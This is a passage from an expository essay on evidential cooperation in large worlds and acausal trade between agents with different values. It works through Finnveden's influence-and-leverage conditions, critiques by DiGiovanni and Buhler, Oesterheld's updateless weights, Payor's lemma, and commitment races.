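| **10%** | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

With square-root utility, an agent has to spend four times as much on an aim to achieve twice as much. Under the Nash solution, the share of resources that each agent spends on the other type's aim is

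q² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

At *q* = 10%, this share is about 1.2%. What each agent achieves for the other type depends on the square root of the share, which is roughly proportional to *q* when *q* is small. As *q* falls, an agent therefore gets less help from each stranger of the type that helps her, and she also thinks any given stranger is less likely to be of that type. Both effects reduce her expected benefit. Treutlein credits this observation to Armstrong, who called it a "double decrease". The gain is approximately half of (*q* / (1 − *q*))², so when *q* is small, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter.

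With logarithmic utility, the first resources an agent spends on an aim achieve far more than later ones. Each agent now spends a share *q* of its resources on the other type's aim. If an agent has a billion units and *q* is 10%, it spends 100 million units on that aim, which achieve 89% as much as the whole billion would. The help each agent gives barely shrinks, so the gains fall mainly because the helpers seem rarer, and the gains are roughly proportional to *q*. If each agent has only 100 units, the gains fall faster, because 10 units achieve only half as much as 100.

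These losses come partly from the two types disagreeing about how common each is. In the table, a *q* of 25% means that each type thinks it makes up three quarters of the population. Treutlein also considers a case where both types agree that the first makes up three quarters and the second a quarter. With square-root utility and a Nash solution that weights each type by how common it is, the first type gains about 23% and the second about 55%. The first type still assigns only a 25% probability to meeting the other, but it gains four times as much as when each type thought it was the more common one.

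Treutlein's calculations assume that all the agents start with the same beliefs about how common each type is, and that their beliefs differ only because each agent has learned its own type. He considers this assumption unrealistic for humans trying to cooperate in this way. Without it, the gains could be smaller still, or the analysis might not work at all.

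## Do agents with different values correlate strongly enough to trade?

Even if Alice knows what Bob wants and which division he would find fair, she has no reason to help him unless her decision is strong enough evidence of his. Near-copies in the dollar game need a correlation above 1/3. That figure assumes that both players must give up the same amount to provide the same benefit, and that they agree about how alike they are. Alice and Bob must give up different amounts, and they may well disagree about how alike they are.

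### Influence and leverage

Finnveden gives each party a separate number for its influence over the other. Alice's influence over Bob is how much more likely she thinks he is to follow a deal if she follows it, and Bob has his own estimate of his influence over her. "Influence" is used loosely here, because nothing Alice does affects Bob and her decision is only evidence about his.

Suppose the deal costs Alice L₁ and brings her G₁ if Bob does his part, and costs Bob L₂ and brings him G₂ if she does hers. Write c₁₂ for her influence over him and c₂₁ for his influence over her. Each of them pays the cost for certain but makes the benefit more likely only by the amount of the influence, so both expect to gain if

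c₁₂ × G₁ > L₁ and c₂₁ × G₂ > L₂.

Now let Bob scale his part up or down by a factor *k*, which multiplies both his own cost and Alice's benefit. Alice needs *k* to be more than L₁ / (c₁₂ × G₁), and Bob needs it to be less than (c₂₁ × G₂) / L₂. Some value of *k* suits them both if the first limit is below the second, which rearranges to

c₁₂ × c₂₁ × (G₂ / L₁) × (G₁ / L₂) > 1.

The fraction G₂ / L₁ is Alice's leverage, or how much Bob gains for each unit she gives up, and G₁ / L₂ is Bob's. A deal is possible if the product of the two influences and the two leverages is greater than 1. The result is the same if Alice scales her part instead. The units cancel, so nobody has to compare a paperclip's value to Alice with a staple's value to Bob.

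In the game where Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5 and he can send her any amount, her leverage is 5 and his is 1. If each has an influence of 0.5 on the other, the product of the leverages and influences is 1.25, which allows only a narrow range of deals around Finnveden's $2.33. If both influences fell to 0.4, the product would be 0.8, and no deal would benefit both, because Alice would need to receive more than $2.50 and Bob would gain only by paying less than $2.

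Strong influence on one side can make up for weak influence on the other. If Alice put hers at 0.25 and Bob put his at 0.9, the product would be 1.125, and any payment between $4 and $4.50 would suit them both. In the dollar game, both leverages are 3, so with equal influence *c* the product is 9*c*². This is more than 1 when *c* is above 1/3, which is also the threshold for near-copies.

Alice can make six staples by giving up one paperclip, and Bob can make one paperclip by giving up one staple. Finnveden supposes that each has an influence of only 0.1 over the other. The product, 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, is far below the 1 needed for a trade to benefit both. For each paperclip she gave up, Alice would gain only if Bob made more than ten, and Bob would gain only if he made less than 0.6 of one. With equal influence, each would need about 0.41 over the other.

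### Many agents of each kind

The result changes if the universe contains huge numbers of agents like Alice and agents like Bob. Finnveden keeps the influence between the two kinds at 0.1 and assumes each agent has an influence of 0.2 over every other agent of its own kind.

Suppose there are a million agents like Alice and a million like Bob. If Alice follows the deal, she should expect about 200,000 more agents like her to follow it, each giving up one paperclip. Her own paperclip hardly matters by comparison. She should also expect about 100,000 more agents like Bob to follow it, so she gains if each of them makes more than two paperclips. If Bob follows the deal, he should expect 600,000 more staples from agents like Alice and 200,000 more agents like him giving up staples, so he gains if each gives up fewer than three. If each agent like Bob gives up 2.5 staples to make 2.5 paperclips,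 Alice's expected net gain from following the deal is 50,000 paperclips, and Bob's is 100,000 staples. If every agent has $6, those like Bob could spend all of it on paperclips while those like Alice spend $2.40 on staples.

With n₁ agents like Alice and n₂ like Bob, the two requirements are

n₂ × c₁₂ × G₁ > n₁ × c₁₁ × L₁ and n₁ × c₂₁ × G₂ > n₂ × c₂₂ × L₂,

where c₁₁ and c₂₂ are the influences within each kind. If one side can scale its part, the numbers of agents cancel and the condition becomes

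(c₁₂ / c₁₁) × (c₂₁ / c₂₂) × (G₂ / L₁) × (G₁ / L₂) > 1.

For Alice and Bob this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 × 1 = 1.5, so a deal exists.

Whether trade is worthwhile now depends on an agent's influence over the other kind relative to its influence over its own. When Alice faces Bob alone, the cost to her aim is certain, while the benefit is only ten percentage points more likely. In a large world, nearly all of the cost falls on other agents who want paperclips, and her decision is only weak evidence about them too. If every influence were a hundred times smaller, the expected costs and benefits would shrink together and the product would still be 1.5, but it would take more agents to make her own certain cost negligible than the surprisingly small number needed with the original influences.

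| Agents of each kind | Paperclips Alice needs for each one given up | Paperclips Bob can afford to make in return |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | More than 10 | Fewer than 0.6 |
| **18** | More than 2.44 | Fewer than 2.45 |
| **1,000,000** | More than 2 | Fewer than 3 |

All this depends on shared values, since Alice has to count a paperclip that a distant agent fails to make as her own loss.

n₁ and n₂ cancel only if the two sides agree on the numbers. If agents like Bob were ten times rarer, a deal would still exist, because each could make ten times as many paperclips, or each agent like Alice could make a tenth as many staples. But Finnveden points out that an agent may reasonably take its own existence as evidence that its kind is common. In this example, a small disagreement would ruin the deal. If each side thought its own kind outnumbered the other by five to four, Alice would need more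 than 2.5 paperclips and Bob would be willing to make fewer than 2.4. The formula also assumes that all agents of a kind are in exactly the same position, and that everyone knows this. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation would survive some variation, but expects it to make fair deals harder to find.

Agents usually have more influence over those who resemble them, so both ratios of influence should normally be below 1, though one of them can exceed 1. Finnveden imagines a follower of EDT who thinks that many AI systems will reason as she does but that few of today's decision-makers do. She may have more influence over the average AI system than over the average human, but the AI systems will also have less influence over humans than over each other. If one in ten humans and eight in ten AI systems reasoned this way, and nobody else correlated with anyone, the two ratios would be 8 and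 1/8, and their product would be 1.

Finnveden suspects that the product of the two ratios is below 1 in all reasonable situations, but he hasn't worked out what the agents would have to believe to guarantee this. If the agents of each kind are numerous and interchangeable and everyone assigns the same probabilities, the product can't be above 1, because it equals the square of the statistical correlation coefficient between the share of one kind that follows the deal and the share of the other kind that does. In the paperclip case the product is 1/4, so the coefficient is 0.5. The agents' leverage has to make up for their weaker correlation with the other kind than with their own.

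### Do like minds want the same things?

The leverage they need depends on how far the correlation drops when values differ. DiGiovanni thinks it plausibly drops a long way, and sees this as a key reason to doubt that ECL can guide the actions of humans and early AI systems, and probably those of advanced superintelligences too. Alice and Bob's leverages multiply to 6, but the product would have to exceed 100 if each kind's influence over the other were a tenth of its influence over itself, and 10,000 if it were a hundredth.

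A large number of trading partners can make up for weak correlations, but not for correlations that are weak *compared with* those among agents who share the same values. Oesterheld grants that an agent's correlation with most others is probably zero or very weak. But if her cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more of them to do so. This isn't a gamble on a tiny chance, as long as their decisions are mostly independent of each other. If her cooperation also makes each of a billion agents who share her values 50% more likely to cooperate, however, she can expect 500 million more of them to make the sacrifice that cooperation requires.

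Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023) makes a similar case, though he thinks DiGiovanni makes it better. Buhler fully accepts that cooperating in this way is rational in theory, but he doubts that it should change anyone's priorities. For that, a person would need to correlate with agents who have different values, find out what those values are and how common each is, and know how to serve them better than she would by pursuing her own. He concentrates on the second requirement. She could meet it by assuming that the agents who correlate with her have roughly the same mix of values as all superrational agents, and then using whatever clues we have about superrational agents in general. Buhler accepts that such clues exist but rejects the assumption.

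1. If two agents' decisions correlate, the likeliest explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or architecture. It is much less likely that they became alike by separate routes.
2. An origin that makes agents decide alike probably also has a large influence on what they value.
3. The agents who correlate with her are therefore an unrepresentative sample of superrational agents.

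Buhler supports the first premise by arguing that, besides sharing a decision theory, the agents must process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence, or they will reach different beliefs about whether they correlate. A person might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it. He asks whether a woman playing a prisoner's dilemma just after lunch is more likely to match herself before lunch or a superrational stranger from elsewhere in the universe who shares none of her origins. He compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related rather than the result of convergent evolution.

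A defender could make the weaker assumption that the correlated agents who *do* have different values are representative. Buhler replies that these agents must also have reached their decisions by one of a few narrow paths, and it would be surprising if those paths were equally open to every kind of agent. The defender would also have to estimate how many of these agents there are compared with the agents who share her values. She could instead try to trace each path and predict the values it leads to, but he thinks this would take simulations so accurate that the effort would outweigh any gain she could hope for. If she acts on a rough guess, he thinks she is much more likely to be a "sucker" than to benefit. He warns that he states these views more strongly than he holds them.

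Correlation surely falls as origins diverge, as the lunch example suggests. But if a change of mood can break the link between a woman and her earlier self, it also weakens her link with agents who share her values. In a large world, all that matters is how strongly she correlates with those agents relative to agents with different values. The argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise, and people who grew up in the same family often want quite different things. In a vast universe, most of the agents who want paperclips may also have originated separately from Alice, in which case Buhler's first premise implies that she correlates weakly with them too. His argument may show that her best trading partners are agents with a similar background and somewhat different aims. She could gain less from them than from complete strangers, and she would still have to find out what they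 want.

### One decision theory, many values

Oesterheld considers whether agents correlate only with very close copies, which would mostly share their values and so have little need to trade. He is sceptical because the proposed decision theories are compatible with a very wide range of minds, and an agent can follow EDT whatever its values.

This shows that an agent with different values could reason like Alice, but not how many do. The same passage partly supports the critics, since Oesterheld says that agents who follow EDT may estimate conditional probabilities by all kinds of methods. Alice and Bob could both follow EDT and still reach opposite conclusions about the same deal if one thinks their decisions are closely linked and the other doesn't.

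Alice's decision to help might even make Bob less likely to help. Oesterheld doubts that such negative correlations are important, because learning that one randomly chosen agent cooperates would normally raise our estimate of how many others do. The average correlation in a large group also can't be much below zero, since two agents who each do the opposite of a third must do the same as each other. But this limit applies only to the average. If all the agents like Alice acted alike and all the agents like Bob did the opposite, the positive correlations within each kind would almost cancel the negative ones between them. The limit therefore can't rule out the one pattern that would make trade between the two kinds impossible. The better argument against that pattern is that nobody has given a reason why agents who want staples should systematically invert the reasoning of agents who want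 paperclips.

### Committing before the details are known

Another reply is that agents with different options may still correlate in a more abstract decision. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of objections and answers, concede that such agents may not know which of their actions correspond. They think this reduces the value of ECL without making it irrelevant, mainly because they are optimistic that many different agents (1) will find it natural to consider committing, from now on, to benefit the combined values of everyone they can cooperate with in this way, (2) are able to make this commitment, and (3) are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to make it. Alice's commitment would then be evidence that agents like Bob make it too, even if nothing they later do resembles what she does.

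If this is right, it also weakens the objection about values, because the reasons to commit, like the reasons to follow Finnveden's procedure, don't depend on an agent's particular values.

In a comment on their post, DiGiovanni called this claim a crux and said it made him somewhat more favourable to ECL, but he still wasn't convinced. He first questioned whether a person can make such a commitment, because intending to do something is different from making one's future self do it. Suppose a person intends to keep such a commitment, and a year later she helps many other values even though this somewhat sets back her own. If she decides to do this on the spot, her act is evidence about agents who face a similar concrete choice, but not about who made the abstract commitment, because she knows that her act didn't come from her own commitment.

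She could try to bind herself in cruder ways, such as spending time in communities with different values until she came to share them. DiGiovanni would be wary of changing his values irreversibly because of an argument this uncertain. An ideal agent could adopt new values in a way that let it drop them if the argument turned out to be confused, but he can't. The more specific her method of binding herself, the fewer distant agents face the same decision, which undermines the third condition.

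This reply is strong for humans but weaker for agents that can rewrite their own goals and for updateless agents, which don't need to bind themselves. For these agents, the open question is whether the third condition holds. An agent that controls most of its world might see very different risks in the same commitment than an agent that controls very little.

Nguyen and Aldred accept that decision-makers may fall into several clusters, with correlation within each cluster but not between clusters. They hope that the values in a cluster would still be roughly representative of a larger group, such as all civilizations that arose by evolution. Buhler rejects a similar assumption, and neither side has much evidence. Oesterheld told Nguyen and Aldred that he values acting on ECL about as much as multiplying by 1.5 to 5 both his own resources and those of the agents who share his values and over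 whom he has strong influence. Buhler thinks ECL isn't worth thinking about in practice.

Influence may also run in only one direction. Nguyen and Aldred imagine that Alice influences Bob, Bob influences Charlie and Charlie influences Alice. They tentatively conclude that Alice should help Charlie, even though she doesn't directly influence him. If she follows the rule of helping whoever influences her, she makes it more likely that Bob follows the same rule and helps her.

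### If there is no correct correlation

The dispute so far has been about how large the correlations are, but some critics doubt that this question has a correct answer. Suppose Alice and Bob are programs, and each has the other's complete code. If they tried to simulate each other, each simulation would have to include another, without end. Alice has to look for signs of correlation instead, such as similar structure or training history. From these she estimates how likely Bob is to help if she helps, and how likely he is to help if she doesn't.

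At most one of these estimates will ever be tested. If Alice doesn't help, no later observation can show what Bob would have done if she had. Someone who uses a poor method to guess which mathematical statements are true will find out as the proofs come in, but someone who uses a poor method to guess what would have followed from a decision nobody made may never find out. Two agents could therefore agree about everything that either can check and still disagree about how strongly their decisions correlate. Embedded equilibrium fills this same gap with a distribution from outside.

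Suppose Alice considers committing to make staples. Her methods suggest that Bob would be less likely to help an agent who had done this, so she doesn't commit. Bob's own methods suggest that he would have responded by making paperclips. They lose the deal, but none of their predictions has proved false, so neither has any reason to change methods.

Agents who meet repeatedly could escape this by occasionally cooperating at random and watching what happens, at the risk of disrupting an arrangement that already works. Alice can't do this, because she will never see what Bob makes. Agents whose estimates happen to fit together might do better and become more common, which would make agents' methods of estimation more similar over time. It isn't clear how strong this effect would be.

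Finnveden's condition uses each side's own estimates of the correlations, so the two sides don't have to agree on them. In a large world, some disagreements cancel out. For example, if agents like Alice assigned correlations twice as high as agents like Bob did, both to their own kind and to the other, the two groups' relative influence would not change.

Other disagreements don't cancel, and they can make a bad trade look good. The proof that the product of the two ratios can't be above 1 assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Oesterheld's queen and king are equally good at making paperclips and staples, so no trade can benefit both. Suppose there are many rulers of each kind, in equal numbers, and each ruler believes it has more influence over the other kind than over its own. Both kinds would then expect to gain by making each other's product, and at least one kind would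 be wrong.

Disagreement can also prevent a deal that would have benefited both sides. In the paperclip case, Alice needs more than two paperclips for each one she gives up, and Bob can offer up to three without losing out if his influence over agents like her is half of his influence over agents like himself. If he thinks it is only a third, he can offer fewer than two, and no deal exists. Alice can't learn his estimate, and if she assumes it matches hers, she will make staples for agents who make no paperclips in return.

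## Can an exchange between different agents be reduced to a symmetric choice?

Alice could avoid much of this guesswork if she and Bob faced the same choice. We could try to show that they do by moving the choice back to a time when neither knew which position they would end up in and both had the same prospects. Or we could keep the timing as it is and argue that if Bob responds to a prediction of Alice, their decisions are correlated, as copies' decisions are.

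### Choosing before the facts are known

Oesterheld describes a game in which making the choice earlier changes the deal. One player values a strawberry cake at 2 and a vanilla cake at 1, and the other player's values are reversed. On day one neither has any cake. They know that on day two they will each get two buttons for a distant machine that makes only one flavour, but they don't know which flavour it will be. One button sends cake to the player who presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake to the other player. Each player can press only one button. They can't communicate, but their decisions about compromises correlate perfectly.

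Suppose that each player can send herself one cake or send the other player 1.2 cakes. On day one, both flavours are equally likely. On day two, the players learn that the machine makes vanilla.

| Rule | Strawberry lover's utility from a vanilla machine | Vanilla lover's utility from a vanilla machine | Each player's average before they know the flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each sends cake to herself** | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
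| **Each sends cake to the other** | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| **All the cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour** | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

On day one the players have symmetric prospects, so it seems reasonable to give their utility functions equal weight. Their total utility is highest if all the cake goes to whoever prefers its flavour, and this rule also gives each player the highest average utility. But once they know that the machine makes vanilla, the rule leaves the strawberry lover with nothing, even though she could have had a cake by ignoring the deal.

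Oesterheld thinks that if the players first considered a compromise on day two, they might more naturally count the strawberry lover's utility twice. A vanilla cake would then be worth the same whichever player had it, so each would send cake to the other to get the extra 20%.

The choice on day two is also symmetric, because the scale of a player's utility is arbitrary. If we halve the vanilla lover's numbers, both players face the same options with the same payoffs. Moving the choice back to day one gives another symmetric choice, but it leads to a different deal. So to reduce an exchange to a symmetric choice, we also have to specify when the players choose.

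As judged on day one, each player would lose 0.4 on average by switching to the later rule, so each would commit to the original weights if she could. An updateless player keeps to them without committing. Oesterheld calls the original weights "updateless weights".

It is hard to see what the strawberry lover gains by keeping to the day-one deal on day two. Sending her cake away is good evidence that the vanilla lover will also follow the rule, but under the rule he keeps his cake. She would have gained only if the machine had made strawberry. A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging has the same structure. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth an average of $4,950. Once the coin has landed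 tails, paying only costs her $100. An updateless player pays anyway. Anyone who thinks she shouldn't pay has the same reason to reject the day-one deal once the flavour is known.

### What moving the choice back can achieve

In Oesterheld's long line, each player can give the next one $5 or keep $2. The example shows how much players can gain by choosing before they know their positions. Once they know them, cooperation breaks down from the first player onward, and everyone ends up with $2.

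Suppose instead that they choose a rule before they learn their positions. The best rule is for everyone except the last player to give. With *n* players, the average payoff is then

(5(n − 1) + 2) / n

dollars, which is $4.97 for a hundred players. They do slightly better than players who never learn their positions, because the last player doesn't waste $2 on a gift that reaches nobody. Even with only two players the average is $3.50, although one of them can do nothing for the other. The player who turns out to be first gets nothing instead of $2, and her only reason to give is that she might have been second.

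Alice and Bob would also benefit from choosing before they knew who would get the better factory. When each has $6, Alice can make six staples or one paperclip, while Bob can make only one of either. Suppose it had once been equally likely that Bob would get the better factory, which could make six paperclips or one staple, and Alice the ordinary one. They could have adopted the rule that whoever has the better factory makes what the other wants. Half the time Alice would lose one paperclip, and half the time she would gain six if Bob followed the rule. If her following the rule raises the probability that Bob follows it by *c*, she expects to gain when 6*c* > 1, or *c* > 1/6.

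When they already know who has the better factory, each needs an influence of about 0.41 over the other. Choosing before they know would therefore more than halve the influence they need. They also wouldn't need to bargain, because any rule that treats them alike would give them equal prospects, so they would rank all such rules in the same order.

### No common starting point

Alice and Bob never reasoned this way, because each has always known which factory they have. They could still ask what they would have agreed to if they hadn't known, but the answer depends on how likely each factory assignment would have seemed. If Alice had thought it only 10% likely that Bob would get the better factory, then under the same rule she would have given up an average of 0.9 paperclips and gained at most 0.6. Distant agents have no obvious way to settle which odds to use.

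If Alice and Bob reason alike and Alice chooses a starting point because it favours her, she should expect Bob to choose one that favours him. Oesterheld illustrates this problem with a donation game in which Dennis decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players don't share his reason for making the exception, and one of them, Dana, is likely to conclude that everyone should cooperate except Dana. Alice and Bob therefore have a reason to avoid favouritism, but this doesn't determine which impartial starting point they should use.

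A causal decision theorist faces a stricter limit, because her commitments can influence only copies or predictions made of her later self. Oesterheld therefore concludes that these commitments don't lead to cooperation with agents in other parts of the multiverse. He allows for a weaker version if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. In that interpretation, the world keeps splitting into branches, so a commitment made now would carry over to agents in all the future branches that share our present as their past.

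Followers of other decision theories don't need to cause each other's choices. A common way of reasoning might take the place of a common past. To show that such agents can cooperate whatever their values are, Oesterheld imagines twenty sadists playing a donation game in which the prizes are hours of torturing someone. If their decisions are correlated enough, it is rational for each to cooperate, which increases the total amount of torture. But the example doesn't resolve DiGiovanni's doubt about how strongly agents with different values correlate in practice.

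Treating values as part of an agent's position raises a deeper problem. The cake players know their tastes on day one and are uncertain only about the machine. Alice has never been unsure whether she wants paperclips. We could imagine an earlier Alice who doesn't yet know what she will want, but an agent with no aims has no reason to prefer one policy to another. If we give this earlier Alice an equal chance of wanting paperclips or staples, she still has to decide how many staples are worth a paperclip, so moving the choice back doesn't solve the problem of setting the weights.

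Oesterheld is less worried about how this would work in practice, because he thinks agents still know very little about the multiverse. To find out that a compromise was bad for her aims, an agent would need to know what decisions other agents face in many distant places and how those decisions affect each set of values. Even if she learns that she loses by it in her own universe, she could still gain elsewhere, so she may in effect still not know whether the compromise is good or bad for her aims overall.

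This is the best case for the reduction, since it relies on ignorance that the agents really have instead of an imagined past. But they could lose that ignorance. Oesterheld warns that investigating whether a compromise benefits oneself can be harmful for people who haven't committed to it, and that they should become updateless before they learn such things. For example, a civilization that discovered a rare way to change large parts of the multiverse might be tempted to stop compromising. Even if the agents knew nothing about their opportunities, only their positions would be alike, and their aims would still differ.

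### Is reciprocity a kind of correlation?

The other reduction leaves Alice and Bob in their actual positions. Since EDT adds the effects of similarity and prediction together, we could treat reciprocity as the part of the correlation that arises through prediction.

It can also be hard to tell the two apart. Suppose Alice and Bob are both inclined to be kind because their ancestors kept meeting kind people. We could call this a similarity between them, or we could call Bob's inclination a crude prediction, inherited from his ancestors, that the people he meets will be kind.

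But living among kind people doesn't by itself explain why Bob's ancestors became kind, since they could have exploited their neighbours. Something must have made it advantageous to be kind to people who were kind in return. If so, the inclination arose from responding to others, which is reciprocity even if nobody consciously predicts anything.

The two sources of correlation can also occur separately, so neither is a special case of the other, although both raise the same conditional probability. Two copies in sealed rooms may choose alike without either having a model of the other, and a good judge of character may respond to someone whose mind works quite differently from her own.

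People who treat either superrationality or exchange as a special case of the other disagree about which is the special case. Oesterheld suggests that it may be superrationality, but in the same passage he observes that a policy of mirroring the other agent can be seen as a way to *create* a correlation, which points towards the opposite classification.

The LessWrong article *acausal trade* classifies such trade as a special case of updateless decision theory. Each party need only think it probable that the other is a powerful optimizer with a certain utility function and can make use of resources. The article then justifies cooperation by symmetry, arguing that if one agent could do best by defecting, so could the other, and they would both defect and do worse. This is the same argument used for copies, and it has the same gap, because knowing that someone is a powerful optimizer doesn't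 show that he will defect if and only if you do. FairBots don't need to assume that their choices match, since each has a rule that makes its action depend on what it can prove about the other.

The argument that trade is a special case of superrationality starts from a complication in the argument for cooperating with a copy. Suppose Bob is just like Alice except that he has never considered whether their decisions are correlated. If Alice cooperates because of the correlation, she does so for a reason Bob doesn't have, so her reasoning may have broken the correlation it relied on. She has to ask whether the outcome of her present reasoning, including this step, is correlated with the outcome of his. She must therefore look for conclusions that remain consistent when each takes the other into account, much as two agents do when they predict each other.

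However, this complication comes from trying to cooperate with another reasoner, and correlation doesn't require one. If Alice had evidence that a certain rock was more likely to fall when she raised her arm, then under EDT she should take that into account. But she couldn't trade with the rock, because it has no policy that responds to hers.

### Agreeing on a norm

Agents could also replace individual trades with a question that everyone can ask. *Acausal normalcy*, an essay about what distant civilizations could agree on, suggests that they should reason about which norms would be broadly acceptable. It argues that this is also more efficient than simulating each other, because an argument about other people's arguments can be short.

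The essay relies on Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that two civilizations both keep a certain norm, and let *y* be the statement "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". Suppose each civilization keeps the norm if it can prove *y*. Each then needs to prove only that a proof of their agreement would be enough to bring it about.

1. If *x* is true, then *y* is true, since *y* only says that *x* holds under a certain condition.
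2. Therefore, if *x* is provable, *y* is provable.
3. Because of the civilizations' policies, if *y* is provable, then *x* is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together imply that if *x* is provable, then *x* is true. This is *y*.
5. We have now proved *y*, so *y* is provable.
6. By step 3, *x* is true, and both civilizations keep the norm.

The argument is shorter than the one for FairBot and doesn't use Löb's theorem. It also doesn't require the civilizations to have the same aims or options. Like the agents who use Finnveden's procedure, they face a common question, but the lemma holds for any *x* on which their policies agree, so it doesn't determine which *x* they should choose.

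The essay proposes norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting someone's consent before entering her home, or a civilization's consent before visiting its planet. Such norms may be easier for agents to think of independently than an exchange rate between paperclips and staples. But these norms can't replace a deal about how many staples Alice should make, since neither she nor Bob crosses the other's boundary by making what they want.

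One commenter on *acausal normalcy* objects that agents who rely on proofs can cooperate only with the few others whose decisions are already entangled with theirs. The commenter sees simulation as a way to create an indirect link between agents who would otherwise have none, but grants that it may be nearly impossible to simulate an agent without being able to prove something about it. However, FairBot uses proofs and can cooperate with a program that shares very little of its code. A policy of responding to the other agent creates the link, whether that policy relies on proofs or simulations.

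### Helping someone who can't help back

Correlation and conditional trade can lead to different actions, most clearly when one agent can help another but can't be helped in return. This is why it matters whether we call one a special case of the other.

Oesterheld describes a circle of six players who can each give the next player $5 or keep $2. No two players can make a deal, but each still has a reason to give because their choices are correlated.

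More complicated conditional policies can also work here. Oesterheld considers a version in which the players repeat the game an unknown number of times and learn what their predecessors did in earlier rounds. If everyone plays tit for tat, a player who stops giving will eventually stop receiving, because the effect travels around the circle. Prediction could have the same effect in a single round. Suppose each player submits a program that gives if it can prove that the previous player's program gives. By the Löb argument, all six programs give. If one person instead submitted a program that refused, the next program would find no proof and refuse too. The refusals would continue around the circle to the program that was supposed to help her, so she would save $2 but lose $5.

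The circle therefore rules out deals between two players, but not conditional policies in general. These policies are more fragile than correlation, though, which only requires each player to resemble the one before her. If a single player fails to pass on the response, the chain breaks for everyone, and a longer circle has more players who might fail.

The two differ more sharply when the players are arranged in a line. If each player gives only when the previous one does, a player who refuses can affect only the players after her, and none of them can help her. Repeating the game doesn't change this. A rule of helping the next player only if that player will help the one after would give most players a reason to cooperate, but the first player would gain nothing by adopting it. If the players' choices are correlated and they don't know their positions, each has a reason to give even without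 this rule.

Agents' values can also mean that only one of them can help the other. Oesterheld imagines Luca, who cares mainly about conscious experience and believes that computation alone can't produce it. Luca also believes that some universes consist only of computation. Nothing that happens in them matters to him, so their inhabitants can't help him. But he thinks that they reason much as he does and care about what happens in his universe, where he can serve their values while giving up little. Luca has nothing to gain from a trade with them, but Oesterheld thinks he should still help, because this makes it more likely that other agents, including some he can't help, will serve his own values.

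The beneficiaries don't even need to know about their helper. In another of Oesterheld's examples, people in universes with very simple laws of physics have little reason to believe that other universes exist, so they cooperate only among themselves. He thinks that people in more complicated universes should still help them. A conditional trade would be impossible, since the people in the simple universes have never considered that their helpers might exist.

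These conclusions hold only if Luca's decision to help people who can't repay him is evidence about agents who could help *him* without being repaid, and those agents may have quite different reasons to act. An agent who knows that nobody can help her gets no such evidence. Another commenter on *acausal normalcy* similarly argues that a being that knew it was the most powerful would probably have no interest in acausal cooperation, and expects interest to decline gradually as power increases. Uncertainty about who is strongest would reduce this effect but might not cancel it, so the commenter would give more weight to the norms of powerful beings. Oesterheld notes that civilizations may have a reason to conceal their strength, because if all of them displayed it, the strongest would learn that it had nothing to fear.

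The two approaches also differ in whom they exclude. Someone looking for trades can ignore anybody who has nothing to offer or doesn't respond to her policy. Oesterheld thinks a player who relies on correlation can safely exclude only agents who don't cooperate superrationally, because every superrational agent knows that this exclusion won't affect her. If she looks for a narrower rule that benefits her at the expense of other cooperators, she has reason to expect that others are looking for rules that exclude her.

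### What the players want to know

A player who relies on correlation may do better not to learn what the others have chosen, as the devious postal worker's forecasts showed. But a trader seems to need that information, since she wants to know whether her partner is keeping his side of the deal.

Much of this contrast comes from the difference between knowing someone's action and knowing his policy. If Alice learns that Bob will make paperclips only if he predicts that she will make staples, she has a stronger reason to make staples. If she learns that he has already made the paperclips, she is like the traveller who has reached the city. She can no longer affect what she receives, so she will keep her side of the bargain only if she sticks to a policy. A FairBot follows such a policy, so it cooperates when it finds a proof that the other program cooperates. A player who chose one act at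 a time could respond to the same proof by defecting to save a dollar.

Learning how the other player decides can hurt a player who relies on similarity. If Alice discovers that Bob decides by a very different method from hers, her choice becomes weaker evidence about his. The difference doesn't prevent a trade, as long as Bob's method responds to what she does.

Prediction also creates an incentive to deceive. If Bob helps those he expects to help him, Alice can gain by appearing helpful and then making paperclips for herself. Oesterheld contrasts superrational cooperation with ordinary causal cooperation, where people can gain by pretending to cooperate and have no causal reason to help in secret. When cooperation rests on correlation, agents don't observe each other's efforts, but one agent's half-hearted effort is evidence that others will do the same. He warns against talking at length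 about cooperation without really trying to serve other agents' values. In a conditional trade, a very accurate predictor would also remove the incentive to deceive, but a trader facing a poor predictor has no similar reason to be sincere.

### Racing to commit

Conditional policies can also lead to races to commit. In the version of the game where Bob has $12, Alice would like him to spend all of it on paperclips, but he would rather spend only $9. Both prefer either deal to no deal.

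If Bob fixes his policy at $9 whatever Alice does, and she predicts this, her best response is to accept. Bob therefore has a reason to settle on his demand before he thinks about hers. Alice has the same reason to insist on $12. If both do so, there is no deal. Since they have no contact, being "first" means having a policy that doesn't depend on a prediction of the other's policy, so that the other has to adapt. It doesn't require acting earlier in time.

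Copies in the dollar game have no division to race over. Players with different stakes could disagree about the division, but if they are strongly correlated, each should take her own decision to race as evidence that the other is racing too. She can then expect that both will make rigid demands and reach no deal, so she has a reason to hold back.

This restraint depends on how strong the correlation is. Suppose insisting on $9 makes Bob think Alice is only slightly more likely to insist on $12, and that otherwise she will probably give in. He then has good reason to insist. Even if we count his response to Alice's predicted policy as a form of correlation, he still has to work out whether she is likely to reason as he does, which is a reason to moderate his demand, or to adapt to his demand, which is a reason to raise it.
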